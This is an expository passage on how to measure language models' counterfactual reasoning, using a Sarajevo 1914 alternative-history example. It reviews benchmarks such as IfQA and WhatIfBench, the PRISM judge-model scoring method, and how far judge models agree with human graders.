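Paraphrases show whether an answer depends on the wording. Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of every question and counted a case as correct if the model got any one of them right, which is generous. A model with an independent 50% chance on each version would pass 87.5% of cases under this rule, but only 12.5% if it had to get all three right. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports accuracy per question as well as per case, which is better for measuring coherence. Yes-or-no questions also need a reversed version, for example "Would Franz Ferdinand have been dead by 31 July 1914?", to catch a model that tends to say yes.

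A model can't use stored history to answer a question about an invented case. For example, King Aldric has no living children, and his heir is his nephew Joren, who signed away his children's rights when he married. Joren's late brother left a son, Tomas. An assassin killed Joren, and when Aldric died two years later, Tomas became king. Who would have become king if the assassin had missed, and who would then have been next in line? The answers are Joren and Tomas, and the prompt contains everything needed to work them out. A model that solves this but fails on Sarajevo can follow the rules of succession, so its error has another cause.

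Finally, the tester should ask each question several times. Language models usually choose each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can get "Franz Ferdinand" in seven conversations and "Karl" in three. A single run would record either a perfect answer or a complete failure. However, ten answers to one question are less informative than answers to ten different questions, because they all depend on the same facts and wording.

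### The three measures

Each answer to a question with a key should get one of four labels: coherent, reversion, overreach, or other failure, such as a refusal. An answer that departs from the key for a reason compatible with the premise, as in argued convergence, counts as coherent. To judge this, the tester can ask for a name followed by one sentence of explanation. A program that only looks for the right name would mark "Karl, not Franz Ferdinand" as correct when the key is Franz Ferdinand.

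Testers should count refusals in the total, because otherwise a model can improve its score by refusing the hard questions. Cohen and colleagues sorted failures into "no effect" (reversion), "abstaining" and "noise", and found that abstaining was often the most common. Slocum and colleagues left refusals out when scoring open-ended questions about recent events, where the original model refused about half the time and the retrained one about a fifth.

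The three measures use only questions for which the model knows the relevant facts:

- **Reversion rate** = reversions ÷ answers to questions whose answer should change
- **Overreach rate** = unexplained changes ÷ answers to questions whose answer should stay the same
- **Fully coherent share** = premises with every answer coherent ÷ premises tested

The reversion and overreach rates have to appear together. A model that ignores every premise has a reversion rate of 100% and an overreach rate of zero, and a model that changes every answer has the reverse. If most answers in a test should stay the same, the model that ignores premises would appear to do well.

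In this invented example, a tester writes eight premises, each with five questions whose answers should change and five whose answers should not, and asks each question once. The model knows all the relevant facts. Of the 40 answers that should change, 28 are coherent, 9 are reversions and 3 are wrong in other ways, so the reversion rate is 9 ÷ 40 = 22.5%. Of the 40 that should stay the same, 6 change without a reason, so the overreach rate is 6 ÷ 40 = 15%. If two of the eight premises have no errors, the fully coherent share is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%.

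These figures are too uncertain to conclude that this model reverts more often than it overreaches. With 40 answers of each kind, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 38% for the reversion rate and from about 7% to 29% for the overreach rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the ten questions on each premise are related. Adding premises would reduce the uncertainty faster than adding questions on the same eight.

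### Why 95% per question is not enough

The fully coherent share is usually much lower than accuracy on single questions. If a model answers each question coherently 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need about 99% on each question.

Errors are seldom independent. A model that ignores a premise will get several questions about it wrong, but may answer every question about other premises correctly. With 95% accuracy and ten questions per premise, the share of fully coherent premises can range from 50%, if no premise has more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall on premises the model gets entirely wrong. In the invented example, 62 of the 80 answers are coherent, or 77.5%. If errors were independent at that rate, only about 8% of premises would be fully coherent, so a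 share of 25% would suggest some clustering, although eight premises are too few to be sure.

The fully coherent share also depends on how many questions each premise has, since a model is more likely to answer all of them coherently when there are three than when there are ten. Filtering out facts a model doesn't know can therefore raise its share just by shortening its test, so two models' shares are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

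## Testing single consequences with short questions

Most published tests of counterfactual reasoning are simpler than the Sarajevo set. Each item has one premise, one question and one right answer, so a program can mark thousands of them. Scores on these tests seem to conflict. On a 2025 test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) did little better than a coin toss when the premise contradicted what they had learned in training. On a different test in 2026, six models scored about 90% or more.

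### Right answers from word association

A model can pick the right answer without working anything out if a word in the premise points to it. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning: Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios*, tested five models for this in 2022. They used texts such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with ..." and compared the probabilities each model gave to "cabbages" and "fish". A second version began "Because cats are carnivores", which made "fish" the right ending. A third kept the vegetarian premise but began the next sentence with "In reality", so "fish" was right again.

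The table shows how often each model preferred "cabbages", or its equivalent, on 10,720 generated items.

| Model | "If cats were vegetarians" (should be high) | "Because cats are carnivores" (should be low) | "If ... In reality" (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 51.9% |
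| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 39.4% |

All five models moved towards "cabbages" when the premise called for it. But four of them hardly moved back when the text returned to reality, which suggests that they were mostly responding to the word "vegetarians". GPT-3 did better, but word cues affected it too. In another experiment, the animals were just "pets", and the text read "If the pets were vegetarians ... In fact, people feed the pets with". The grammar implies that the pets are not vegetarians, yet GPT-3 chose "fish" only 47.6% of the time.

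These models are long out of date, but the "In reality" control is still useful. After the Sarajevo premise, a tester can ask, "In reality, who succeeded Franz Joseph?" If a model answers "Franz Ferdinand" here, its correct answer to the counterfactual question may also have come from association.

### When the premise contradicts stored facts

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models could combine a premise with stored knowledge about causes. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about whether a given event causes another, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers sorted the premises by how they relate to what a model already knows.

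| Premise | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly higher after fine-tuning |
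| Is irrelevant to the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; GPT-5 nearly perfect |

GPT-4o performed well when the premise agreed with its stored knowledge, less well when the premise added to that knowledge, and close to chance when the two conflicted. Having it write out its reasoning step by step instead of answering directly, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, did not solve the problem.

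GPT-5 (Thinking), which reasons before it answers, was almost perfect at ignoring irrelevant premises but scored between 60% and 75% when the premise added something new. Yamin and colleagues describe the collapse on contradicting premises for the models as a group and don't make an exception for GPT-5.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 160 counterfactual questions with worked explanations. This helped a lot with new information, somewhat with irrelevant premises, and barely with contradictions. They could not fine-tune GPT-5. Fine-tuning a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made it worse at ignoring irrelevant premises, and so more prone to overreach in the sense used for Sarajevo.

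If the stored facts gave the wrong answer to every question, a model that always reverted to them would score 0% and one that always followed the premise would score 100%, so a score near 50% does not mean that the models always reverted. Yamin and colleagues describe answers that swung between stored facts and the premise. A yes-or-no score also can't distinguish a model that follows the premise half the time from one that is guessing.

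Some of the errors may come from the questions. Yamin and colleagues made contradicting premises by asking a language model for the opposite of an event's usual effect, giving it examples such as cancer causing a longer life. These are miracle premises, and nothing in the prompt explains how they came about. The prompt for direct answers also invited the model to extrapolate beyond the context. In the cactus question, the expected answer is "yes" because if rain makes deserts expand, there is more room for cacti. But the premise does not say that heavy rain has stopped rotting cactus roots, so a careful reader could answer "no".

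### Learning to copy the premise

Yamin and colleagues suspected that training chatbots to be factually accurate makes them stick to stored facts. To avoid this effect, they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on an invented world of random entities linked by random relations. The models memorised the individual links, and training continued until they could combine two links to answer new questions. For example, a model that had learned that A is the parent of B and that B lives in C could work out where A's child lives.

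Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on questions with a counterfactual premise, in equal numbers of three types:

- **The premise changes the first link**, as when Paris moves to Spain and the question is what language people speak there.
- **The premise changes the second link**, as when Paris moves to Italy and the question is about the Eiffel Tower.
- **The premise is irrelevant.** If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?

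The models quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the entity that the premise introduced. This works whenever the premise changes the second link, because the premise then contains the answer ("Italy"). Accuracy on those questions rose early and later fell. The models never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises, although a third of their training examples had them.

In a control experiment, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write out the links between two entities, with no counterfactual involved. The models reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning had not simply damaged their memory. When counterfactual questions were part of the original training rather than added in fine-tuning, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst question type, and did so faster if a special marker preceded each counterfactual question. A small transformer can therefore learn to answer counterfactual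 questions, at least in a world with a few simple relations.

The copying shortcut also works on one of the Sarajevo questions. The right answer to "Who would have succeeded Franz Joseph?" is "Franz Ferdinand", and his name is in the premise. Copying fails on the question about who would have been next in line on 22 November 1916, because the answer is Karl and the premise never mentions him. A tester should include some questions like this for every premise, and some where copying a name gives a clearly wrong answer.

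### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Logic puzzles test the conflict in a purer form. "All cats are dogs, so some cats are dogs" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on five existing sets of such problems and a new set of 1,800. In the new set, half the conclusions agree with common knowledge and half contradict it. The models were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed, not whether it was true.

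On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it wasn't. But the models differed widely, as two of the older sets show. One contains short syllogisms like the cat example, and the other, FOLIO, contains longer arguments told as stories.

| Model | Syllogisms, believable | Syllogisms, unbelievable | FOLIO, believable | FOLIO, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
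| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9% | 28.0% | 86.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 76.1% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 98.6% | 97.6% | 94.6% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.9% | 76.1% |

The last two are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They had almost no gap on the syllogisms but a gap of about 15 points on FOLIO. Reasoning helped most where the problem was short and its form was obvious.

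The gap did not widen when Joishy and colleagues added steps to the argument, but it did depend on the argument's logical form. It was small for "if p then q; p; therefore q" and above 30 points for some forms with negation, such as "p or q; not p; therefore q".

These averages cover only valid arguments, where the right answer is "yes". A model that tends to say "no" to unbelievable conclusions loses points here, but would gain points on invalid arguments with such conclusions. Joishy and colleagues had no labels for which conclusions were believable in four of the six sets, so they used the models' own judgements. In the two sets drawn from a test called KNOT, this left about 15 conflicting cases for every believable one.

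The puzzles also don't test an ability that historical counterfactuals require, which is recalling the facts that the premise leaves unchanged. The prompt already contains every fact the model needs.

Joishy and colleagues then tried a remedy they call Flag & Reason. They asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct and, after it replied, gave it the logic problem in the same conversation. The average gap fell from 14 points to 7, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-4o's score on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions rose from 76.1% to 99.8%. Putting both requests in one prompt gave no improvement.

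Their explanation is that the separate step lets a model acknowledge the conflict and then set it aside. The models' written reasoning fits this, since recalled facts and expressions of doubt influenced it less after the model had flagged the conflict. The step did little for models that already reasoned at length, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 got worse on four of the six sets.

For historical questions, the equivalent would be to ask "Who succeeded Franz Joseph in 1916?", wait for "Karl", and then give the premise and the counterfactual question. This is worth trying as an experimental condition. A control question asked in the same conversation could also change the result it is meant to check, which is a reason to ask control questions in separate conversations.

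### From 27% to 93% on IfQA

*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of short counterfactual questions, contains more than 3,800 questions that 188 paid online workers wrote from Wikipedia passages. About half of the answers are names, and most of the rest are numbers and dates. One question asks which mountain would be the world's highest if Mount Everest dropped by 300 metres. A model has to recall the heights of Everest (8,848 metres) and K2 (8,611 metres), subtract 300 metres from Everest's height, and compare the two.

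The main score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to one on a list of accepted answers. In 2023, GPT-3 scored about 27% when it reasoned step by step from memory, and about 46% when it could read Wikipedia passages found by a search program. One question asked when the video game *Elmo's ABCs* would have come out in Europe if its European release had coincided with the North American one. The right answer is 1999. GPT-3 invented two release dates and answered 2000. A different system read the correct passage but reverted to the actual European date, 2001.

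*The Illusion of What If* reports IfQA scores for six leading models of 2026. They range from 89.71% for GLM-5.1 to 93.00% for Qwen3-Max, with GPT-5.5 at 92.57% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 91.86%. All six scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 700. A test of that size would have a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the models means little. The same models scored far lower on the paper's own open-ended questions.

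*The Illusion of What If* also describes CRASS, an earlier test that Frohberg and Binder published in 2022. CRASS turns counterfactual conditionals into short questions and compares a model's answers with ones that people have validated. Like IfQA, it suits cases with a definite answer.

High scores on IfQA show that current models can handle many everyday counterfactuals, but the answers to many of its questions are already in the historical record. One asks when the Tokyo Olympics would have started if Covid-19 had not spread. The answer is the originally planned date, 24 July 2020, so a model only has to recall the plan. The Sarajevo question is harder in this respect, because there was no plan for Franz Ferdinand to take the throne in November 1916.

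Some of IfQA's answers are doubtful. One question asks which team LeBron James would have played for in 2018–19 if he "had not been traded" to the Los Angeles Lakers. The listed answer is the Cleveland Cavaliers. But according to the accompanying passage, James had already opted out of his Cleveland contract and was free to sign with anyone, so he was not traded and might not have stayed. A model that gives the listed answer has matched the question writer's assumption that he would have stayed in Cleveland. Newer models may also have seen the questions during training, because IfQA has been public since 2023.

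### Why the scores disagree

Part of the rise in IfQA scores must come from newer models being better overall, so the rise doesn't show that they are better at counterfactual reasoning in particular. GPT-3 often failed because it lacked the relevant facts, as with the invented release dates, and a model with more knowledge would score higher even if it reasoned no better. Asking for the underlying facts without the counterfactual premise, as in the Sarajevo controls, would separate gains in knowledge from gains in reasoning.

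Accepting a premise is also much easier than working out its consequences. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false statement before a question that asked for the same fact, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time. Those questions need no second step, unlike "Who would have succeeded Franz Joseph?" and many of the questions in Yamin and colleagues' test. Joishy and colleagues found that longer arguments did not widen the gap, so length alone is not the problem. The difficulty may come from having to take one fact from the prompt and the next from memory.

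Some newer tests remove that difficulty. *CRiT-QA* (2026) changes every fact in a chain and rewrites the supporting documents to match, so a model can find the whole chain in the text. This tests reading well, but a historical counterfactual changes one link and requires the model to recall the others.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models follow a false premise. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement less often, 85.1% of the time, when it had already given its own answer and the prompt then announced that a new source disagreed. This looks like the opposite of the Flag & Reason result, where answering from memory first made models better at following premises. The instructions probably explain the difference. Joishy and colleagues told the models to ignore what was true, whereas Jeripity Venkata's prompt only reported that a source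 disagreed, so a model could reasonably keep its own answer. When Jeripity Venkata told models to rely on their own knowledge, they followed the false statement between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A historical question should therefore make clear that the premise is a supposition and that the model should reason from it.

Researchers disagree about whether well-known facts are harder to override. Jeripity Venkata found that they are harder to override once a model has committed to its own answer. Llama 4 Maverick gave way on 84.6% of the least-viewed topics but only 53.8% of the most-viewed ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change over time or be disputed predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Li and colleagues, however, found that their older models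 followed a counterfactual premise more strongly when they knew the real fact better. They suggest that models may also have seen more counterfactuals about familiar things. Jeripity Venkata's and Li's findings are compatible if the word "if" signals a hypothetical to the model in a way that a bare contradiction does not. Both effects could apply to the assassination at Sarajevo, which is very famous and has long prompted speculation about what would have happened without it.

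Unfamiliar material also causes errors. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, then asked nine recent models the same questions about both versions. All nine did worse on the invented version when the answer depended on the replaced details, with drops of up to 15.7 points on some types of question. When they answered wrongly, they rarely gave the real-world answer. A fall in accuracy on an unusual premise therefore does not by itself show that a model has reverted to real-world facts. A model might also fail the invented case of King Aldric partly because the names are unfamiliar, even if it understands the succession rule.

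These studies differ in models, wording, fame of the facts and type of question, so comparing their scores can't show which factor matters most. A tester could use one model and vary the other factors one at a time. For each premise, one question would name the thing that changed ("Would Franz Ferdinand have been the heir on 31 July 1914?") and another would not ("Who would have been next in line on 22 November 1916?"). Half of the premises would concern famous events and half obscure ones, and the model would answer every question both immediately and after reasoning.

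That makes eight combinations. With 50 premises of each kind, a score of 80% in any one combination would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The design could therefore detect a drop to chance, but measuring smaller effects would require several hundred premises.

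## Scoring open-ended alternative histories

The last question in the Sarajevo set, whether there would have been a general European war by the end of 1918, has no answer key. A good answer is an essay that follows the consequences of the archduke's survival over several years, and two good essays can disagree about the war. *The Illusion of What If* presents a way to grade such essays by machine. Its test, WhatIfBench, has 220 "what if" questions, and its scoring method, PRISM, grades the reasoning without prescribing a right ending.

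### From 611 questions to 220

WhatIfBench draws on 611 candidate questions from the *What If* column of the web comic xkcd, the question sites Quora and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, and the forum AlternateHistory. Each question needed a clear premise, consequences that nobody could simply look up, more than one plausible outcome, and enough context for someone to write marking criteria. Reviewers accepted 14.9% of the candidates unchanged and 21.1% after revision. Of the 220 accepted questions, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 mix the two. About 40% of the history and society questions are about states, regimes and the broad course of history. Wars and geopolitics form the next largest group.

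This filter is looser than the five steps described earlier for choosing a premise, because it doesn't require a point of divergence. The researchers give the example "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", an outcome that no single event could have brought about. As with President Gore and Iraq, a model may also have learned ready-made answers from the sites where the questions appeared.

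### How PRISM scores an answer

A judge model is a language model that grades other models' answers. PRISM uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, and the grading has five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 cuts the answer into short claims, each giving one event, state of affairs or mechanism.
2. It connects the claims with arrows and labels each arrow. The result is a causal graph of the answer, which maps what the answer states and not what caused what in the world. Only arrows labelled cause, condition, result or consequence count towards the score. Labels such as contrast and background do not.
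3. It looks at each causal arrow again, next to the whole answer, and decides yes or no: does the answer explicitly state this link? Its instructions are to answer no unless both claims appear, the direction is clear, and the wording expresses dependence and not just sequence.
4. It marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion of a rubric, which is a list of marking criteria written for that question. Each criterion comes with descriptions of what earns a 1 or 2, a 3 or 4, and so on.
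5. A formula combines the marks.

The formula has three parts. The researchers call the first two the Process Metric and the Rubric Metric.

- **Link score** = links that got a yes ÷ all causal links in the graph (zero if there are none)
- **Rubric score** = sum of the criterion marks ÷ (10 × number of criteria)
- **Final score** = (average link score over all questions + average rubric score over all questions) ÷ 2

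Here is an invented answer to the Sarajevo question: "Franz Ferdinand survived, so Austria-Hungary sent Serbia no ultimatum. Without an ultimatum, no European war broke out in 1914. Franz Ferdinand became emperor in 1916, and Karl became heir." Suppose GPT-5.4 finds three causal links, from the archduke's survival to the lack of an ultimatum, from the lack of an ultimatum to peace, and from the accession to Karl's new position. The first two pass because "so" and "without" mark the dependence. The third fails because "and" expresses only sequence. The link score is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Yet the third link is the most certain, since it follows from the marriage settlement of 1900, while historians dispute the second.

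The rubric step also has caps, which limit the average mark of an answer with a serious fault.

| Fault | Highest average mark |
|---|---|
| Does not directly address the premise | 4 |
| Mostly general background or summary | 5 |
| Gives conclusions without mechanisms | 6 |
| Serious contradiction, drift from the premise, or major factual error | 6 |
| Misses a major part of the rubric | 7 |
| Too confident about speculation | 8 |

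One weakness is that GPT-5.4 has to apply these caps itself, by choosing criterion marks whose average stays under the limit. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade open-ended law exams, recommends leaving sums to ordinary code because models make addition mistakes. A tester could ask the judge model only whether each fault is present and let a program apply the cap.

### Results for six models

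The researchers tested six leading models of 2026. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Links, history and society | Rubric, history and society | Links, all questions | Rubric, all questions | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.38 | 61.98 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.72 | 52.02 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 52.28 | 50.61 | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
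| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.53 | 52.74 | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.42 | 43.17 | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.63 | 46.93 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

GPT-5.5 came first because of its rubric score. On history and society, Claude Opus 4.7 scored very slightly higher on links, but GPT-5.5 scored ten points higher on the rubric. Every model did worse on history and society than on science, by 8 to 16 points on links but only 2 to 5 points on the rubric.

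Four smaller models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 40.80 and 44.36. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

The WhatIfBench ranking of the six models is very different from the ranking on IfQA, the test of short counterfactual questions, where Qwen3-Max came first. It almost matches the ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability. The rank correlation is 0.94, which means that one pair of neighbouring models has swapped places. The researchers conclude that the tests capture complementary abilities. Another possibility is that WhatIfBench mostly rewards general ability, including the habit of writing thorough essays, but six models are too few to tell.

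Scores also depend on the prompt. CausalCoT, a prompt designed for causal questions, raised GPT-5.5's link score on history and society from 57.38 to 68.32 and lowered its link score on science from 72.77 to 63.98, so its history score became the higher of the two. The finding that history is harder therefore holds for the standard prompt, and may not be good evidence of how well the models understand history. A second specialised prompt, CoIn, had a similar effect on history and lowered the science score less. The final score rose by 2.63 points with CausalCoT and 1.35 with CoIn.

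### Faults in the weak answers

The researchers then labelled the faults in every answer that scored below 60, using the scores and GPT-5.4's written reasons. One answer could have several faults. "Premise drift" means departing from the premise, including reversion. A "causal gap" is an unsupported link or a missing step, and a "broken chain" is a line of consequences that does not hold together over the whole answer.

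| Model | Premise drift | Missing mechanism | Rubric requirements not met | Causal gap | Broken chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 18.8% | 15.9% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 34.9% | 27.5% | 60.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 38.8% | 47.8% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 29.7% | 41.3% | 70.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.8% | 57.2% | 44.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |
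| GLM-5.1 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 66.5% | 48.7% |

These are percentages of the answers that scored below 60, and the number of such answers differs by model. In the first column, GPT-5.5 drifts from the premise in one out of seven of those answers, not one out of seven of all its answers.

The number of weak answers from each model can be inferred, because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of answers. All five percentages for GPT-5.5 fit a group of 69, and all five for Claude Opus 4.7 fit a group of 109. The same method gives 134 for Gemini, 138 for DeepSeek, 152 for Qwen and 158 for GLM. On that basis, GPT-5.5 drifted in 10 weak answers (4.5% of all 220 answers), Claude Opus 4.7 in 33 (15%), and GLM-5.1, the worst, in 61 (28%). These are minimum figures, because answers scoring 60 or more got no labels.

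The high rates of causal gaps among weak answers are less informative. A low link score helps to put an answer in the weak group, and the labels draw on the same scores, so these answers were always likely to show many causal gaps.

### Women as combat pilots

The paper includes one fully marked example, for the question "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?" In the model's answer, letting women fly in combat would have brought a modest military benefit and a much larger social change. The answer cites the Women Airforce Service Pilots (WASP), who already ferried and tested aircraft but could not fight. According to the answer, the Allies would have won either way, and women with combat records would have strengthened the postwar case for equal rights. GPT-5.4 marked the answer on five criteria.

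| Criterion | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible point of divergence | 3 | Discusses what would follow from the policy, but not what earlier change could have led to it |
| How the military would have taken women in | 5 | Mentions WASP as a source of pilots, but not recruitment, training changes, rank or units |
| Effects on the war | 6 | Suggests sensible roles and a modest effect, but little on scale, region or limits such as aircraft supply |
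| Effects after the war | 6 | Connects service to veterans' status and women's rights, but says little about backlash or jobs |
| Discipline and uncertainty | 5 | Coherent, with words like "probably", but no comparison with Soviet women pilots |

The marks add up to 25 out of 50, so the rubric score is 50%.

The lowest mark is for not saying what event brought about the change, which a well-written item would have stated. The model's instructions also gave no indication that it should supply the event, since they only asked it to answer carefully and directly.

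The answer is coherent in the sense used for Sarajevo. It keeps women in combat throughout, it leaves American industrial power as it was, and GPT-5.4 found no obvious contradictions in it. It lost half its marks because of what it left out, so a score of 50 on WhatIfBench doesn't mean that half of an answer's reasoning was incoherent. The gap between 64.62 and 100 is partly due to omissions.

### Agreement with people and with a second judge

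In three audits of the causal graphs, human auditors accepted at least 98.7% of the claims GPT-5.4 had extracted and between 88.7% and 92.3% of the arrows. Human graders also scored answers, so PRISM's scores could be compared with a person's, and one person's scores with another's.

| Score | Correlation, two people | Correlation, PRISM and a person | Average gap, two people | Average gap, PRISM and a person |
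|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.918 | 0.812 | 7.5 points | 10.1 points |
| Rubric | 0.921 | 0.875 | 2.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Final | 0.937 | 0.833 | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |

PRISM's scores agree fairly well with those of human graders, though less well than the graders' scores agree with each other. A typical error of six points on one essay matters little in an average over 220 questions, if the errors fall in both directions. It matters more when judging a single essay. PRISM's rubric scores also rank the answers noticeably differently from the human graders' scores (a rank correlation of 0.726, against 0.888 between human graders).

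The researchers do not identify the human graders or give separate figures for history. If none of the graders was a historian, the close agreement shows that PRISM scores answers much as educated readers do, and both may miss the same mistakes.

Studies in other fields have found similar levels of agreement. *PRBench* (2025) had experts and judge models mark answers to 101 professional tasks against experts' criteria. Two of the three judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.60 compared with 0.59. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Nagl describes a test of American legal research in which judge models agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys (0.71 to 0.73) more closely than the attorneys agreed with each other (0.64). He warns that the two figures are not directly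 comparable. A majority verdict is less erratic than one person's, so it is easier to agree with.

Judge models also tend to favor the majority view. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners disagreed on points that the grading rules did not settle. Of 26 judge models, 22 gave marks that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. Alternative histories often involve minority positions. A judge model might mark down an essay that defends Schroeder's view that war was almost unavoidable in 1914, because most of its training data supports other views.

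To check whether GPT-5.4 favours models from its own maker, OpenAI, the researchers repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5, a rival company's model. The ranking did not change, and final scores moved by 0.63 points on average. GPT-5.5 gained slightly under Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost slightly, so favouritism does not explain the order. Individual columns moved more; for example, Qwen3-Max's link score on history and society rose from 49.42 to 53.99.

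Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, as Han and Kim (2026) showed in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had five judge models from three companies grade texts that people had already graded. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, clarify the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with the human experts. On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Judges can also make the same mistakes as each other and as the models they grade.

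### Length and empty answers

Judge models often prefer longer answers, so the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for longer and for shorter essays. It scored 65.21 with longer essays and 65.58 with shorter ones, compared with 64.62 with the standard prompt, so padding does not seem to help, at least for this model. These differences also give a rough idea of how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to quality. Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 are only 0.27 points apart in the main results, which is too small a gap to rank one above the other.

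Another control used answers that only restated the question. They scored 2.05 for links and 10.04 on the rubric, so their final score was 6.04. The rubric score can't fall below 10, because the lowest mark on each criterion is 1. This control shows that empty answers fail, but it isn't a very demanding test.

A harder control would use good essays with a planted fault. A tester could take ten strong answers to the Sarajevo question and add a sentence to each, such as "In July, Vienna sent Serbia its ultimatum over the archduke's murder." A sound scoring method should give all ten a lower score.

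### Stated links and true links

PRISM might well fail that control, because its judge checks only whether the answer states a link, not whether the link is true or could exist under the premise. "Because Franz Ferdinand survived Sarajevo, Karl became emperor in 1916" would pass, since it contains both claims, the direction is clear, and "because" expresses dependence. The researchers acknowledge that the link score measures how coherent and well supported an answer is in its own terms, not whether its causes are real.

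This matters most for reversion. An essay could ignore the premise and describe the real July crisis, explaining clearly how the murder led to the ultimatum, the ultimatum to Austria's declaration of war, and so on. Because every link is explicit, its link score could reach 100. An answer that doesn't address the premise can still average 4 out of 10 on the rubric, which is a rubric score of 40. The final score could then be as high as 70, above GPT-5.5's average. The essay wouldn't appear in the table of premise drift either, since the fault labels cover only answers below 60. No real answer is likely to be so extreme, but half of the final score doesn't penalize the error that a counterfactual test most needs to catch.

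The link score is also sensitive to style. GPT-5.4 extracts the links from the answer and then checks whether the answer contains them, so a perfect extraction and a lenient check would give every answer 100. The human auditors accepted 93% to 95% of the extracted causal relations as valid, but the strict yes-or-no check passed only 54% to 66%. Many of the rejected links were therefore probably implied in the essay rather than stated. Historians often leave such links implicit. The large effect of the causal prompt fits this explanation, since a prompt about causes may lead a model to state more of its links.

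A tester could repair much of this by also asking, for each link, whether the cause still exists under the premise and whether such a cause would plausibly have had such an effect. A judge model could answer the first question if the tester supplied a list of what the premise removes, which for Sarajevo includes the murder, the ultimatum and the mourning in Vienna. Answering the second requires evidence about the period, and so a historian or a good collection of sources. In the invented answer above, the second question would distinguish the accession, which a family law settles, from the claim that there would have been no war without an ultimatum.

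### Grading by historians

Experts notice fatal errors that a judge model can miss even when it is given the right criteria. Nagl reports a Polish study in which a model wrote three legal judgments for a professional exam. A judge model that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three because each contained a fundamental error. A historian would likewise reject an essay on 1914 in which Germany attacks France for a reason that no German leader held.

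Writing the rubric might also require historians. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small and large judge models gave exam answers the same scores when they had a rubric, but that scores were inflated and diverged between judges without one. Nearly all the benefit came from one part of the rubric, the official answer. An open-ended counterfactual has no official answer, so the rubric's other criteria have to guide the judges instead.

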